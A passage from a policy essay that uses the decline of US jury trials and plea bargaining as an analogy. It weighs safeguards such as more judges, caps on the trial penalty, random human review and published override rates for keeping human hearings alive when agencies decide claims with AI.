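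Crootof was writing before modern language models, and one part of her argument is now dated. An agency can now change a model's behavior with a paragraph of new instructions, and suppliers replace their models often. Rules may therefore change too easily, since a new version could treat claims differently without anyone noticing. Everything around the model is more likely to become fixed, including staffing levels and deadlines that depend on getting an answer in seconds. American law adapted to plea bargaining in the same way.

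### Which safeguards would have saved the jury

A useful test of any safeguard for human decisions is whether it would have kept jury trials common.

Hiring more judges is the most familiar proposal. Curl and colleagues cite scholars who have urged it since 1979, and they think it more realistic than Arbel does. Congress could fund the judges by taxing investors who finance lawsuits, or by requiring lawyers to do free work and letting them pay to opt out. But more judges would not have stopped the decline in jury trials. Shah and Levy date the last comprehensive expansion of the district courts to 1990, and by U.S. Courts' count, civil trials fell by more than half over the next 15 years. More recently, the average number of vacant judgeships fell from about 75 in the year to June 2022 to about 22 in the year to June 2026, yet completed trials per judgeship went from 16 to 15.

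Even a requirement that nobody can waive can be avoided. In New York under *Cancemi*, a defendant couldn't agree to a trial with eleven jurors but could still plead guilty and have no jury at all. To keep trials common, the law would have had to require a trial even after a confession, as Germany did. With about 82,000 federal defendants a year, American courts could have managed that only by making trials much shorter. The duties that the EU and the Kerala High Court impose on judges who use AI take time on every case, which tempts overworked judges to sign drafts without reading them.

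Limiting the trial penalty, the longer sentence a defendant risks by refusing to plead guilty, would probably have done the most to preserve criminal jury trials. A defendant who cares only about his average sentence should go to trial if his chance of acquittal is greater than the discount for pleading guilty. With the 35% discount in the federal guidelines, he needs better than a 35% chance. If the law capped the discount at 10%, he would need just over a 10% chance. An American Bar Association task force called in 2023 for an end to the trial penalty. A cap would hurt defendants with no real defense, who would lose a discount they want, and would require courts to hold more trials. Prosecutors could also evade it by bargaining over charges instead of sentences. An equivalent rule would bar an agency that uses AI from charging for a human hearing or paying more to people who accept the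 software's decision.

Delay also discourages people from requesting hearings, and protecting hearing capacity when demand falls would limit that delay, as in the waiting-time example. This wouldn't have saved the jury, since trials vanished from courts that kept their judges. It also costs money, because an agency that guarantees 60 hearings a month and receives 40 requests must pay for 20 unused hearings.

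The agency could use those 20 places to have officials decide randomly chosen claims from scratch, without seeing the software's answer. A thousand such decisions would show how often officials and software disagree, to within about three percentage points, and would keep the officials in practice. Curl and colleagues propose a related idea, a voluntary AI track alongside the courts, which would ease the pressure on judges and let researchers compare the two. But that comparison would be misleading if people with unusual cases tended to choose the human, a problem that random selection avoids.

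Randomly assigning cases to juries would have been expensive and often unfair. Sending one in 100 federal defendants to trial would have added about 820 trials in 2025, many for people who wanted a deal, and courts bring in an average of 54 people for each jury selection. Trials would have survived but stayed rare. An agency could avoid the unfairness by giving each claimant the better of the two decisions, though this would take officials' time and lead to some overpayments.

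Publishing how often officials override the software is the easiest safeguard to adopt and probably the weakest. Decades of published trial figures didn't stop the decline of jury trials. The law professor Alexandra Lahav, whom Curl and colleagues cite, has proposed that courts log discovery requests so that researchers can measure abuse. Agencies could log overrides the same way. The main risk is that an override rate alone can give a false sense of security.

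More judges, better statistics and protected budgets do not address the cause that Langbein identified, the amount of work a contested case involves. Curl and colleagues describe ways for judges to limit that work. A judge can appoint one neutral expert instead of letting each side hire its own, or appoint a special master, an outsider who supervises discovery. The parties pay for these appointees and lose some control over their own case. But such limits would make it harder for lawyers to spend the savings from AI on more filings, so Vital and Clark's prediction may depend on them.

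Strict limits on the length of trials would probably have kept juries busy, as they were at the Old Bailey, but would have meant giving up protections that few people would now do without. AI might ease that trade-off. If software can find the contradictions among a thousand documents in an hour, a two-day trial could be as thorough as a two-week trial is today, but the judge would have to stop the lawyers from filling the time saved.
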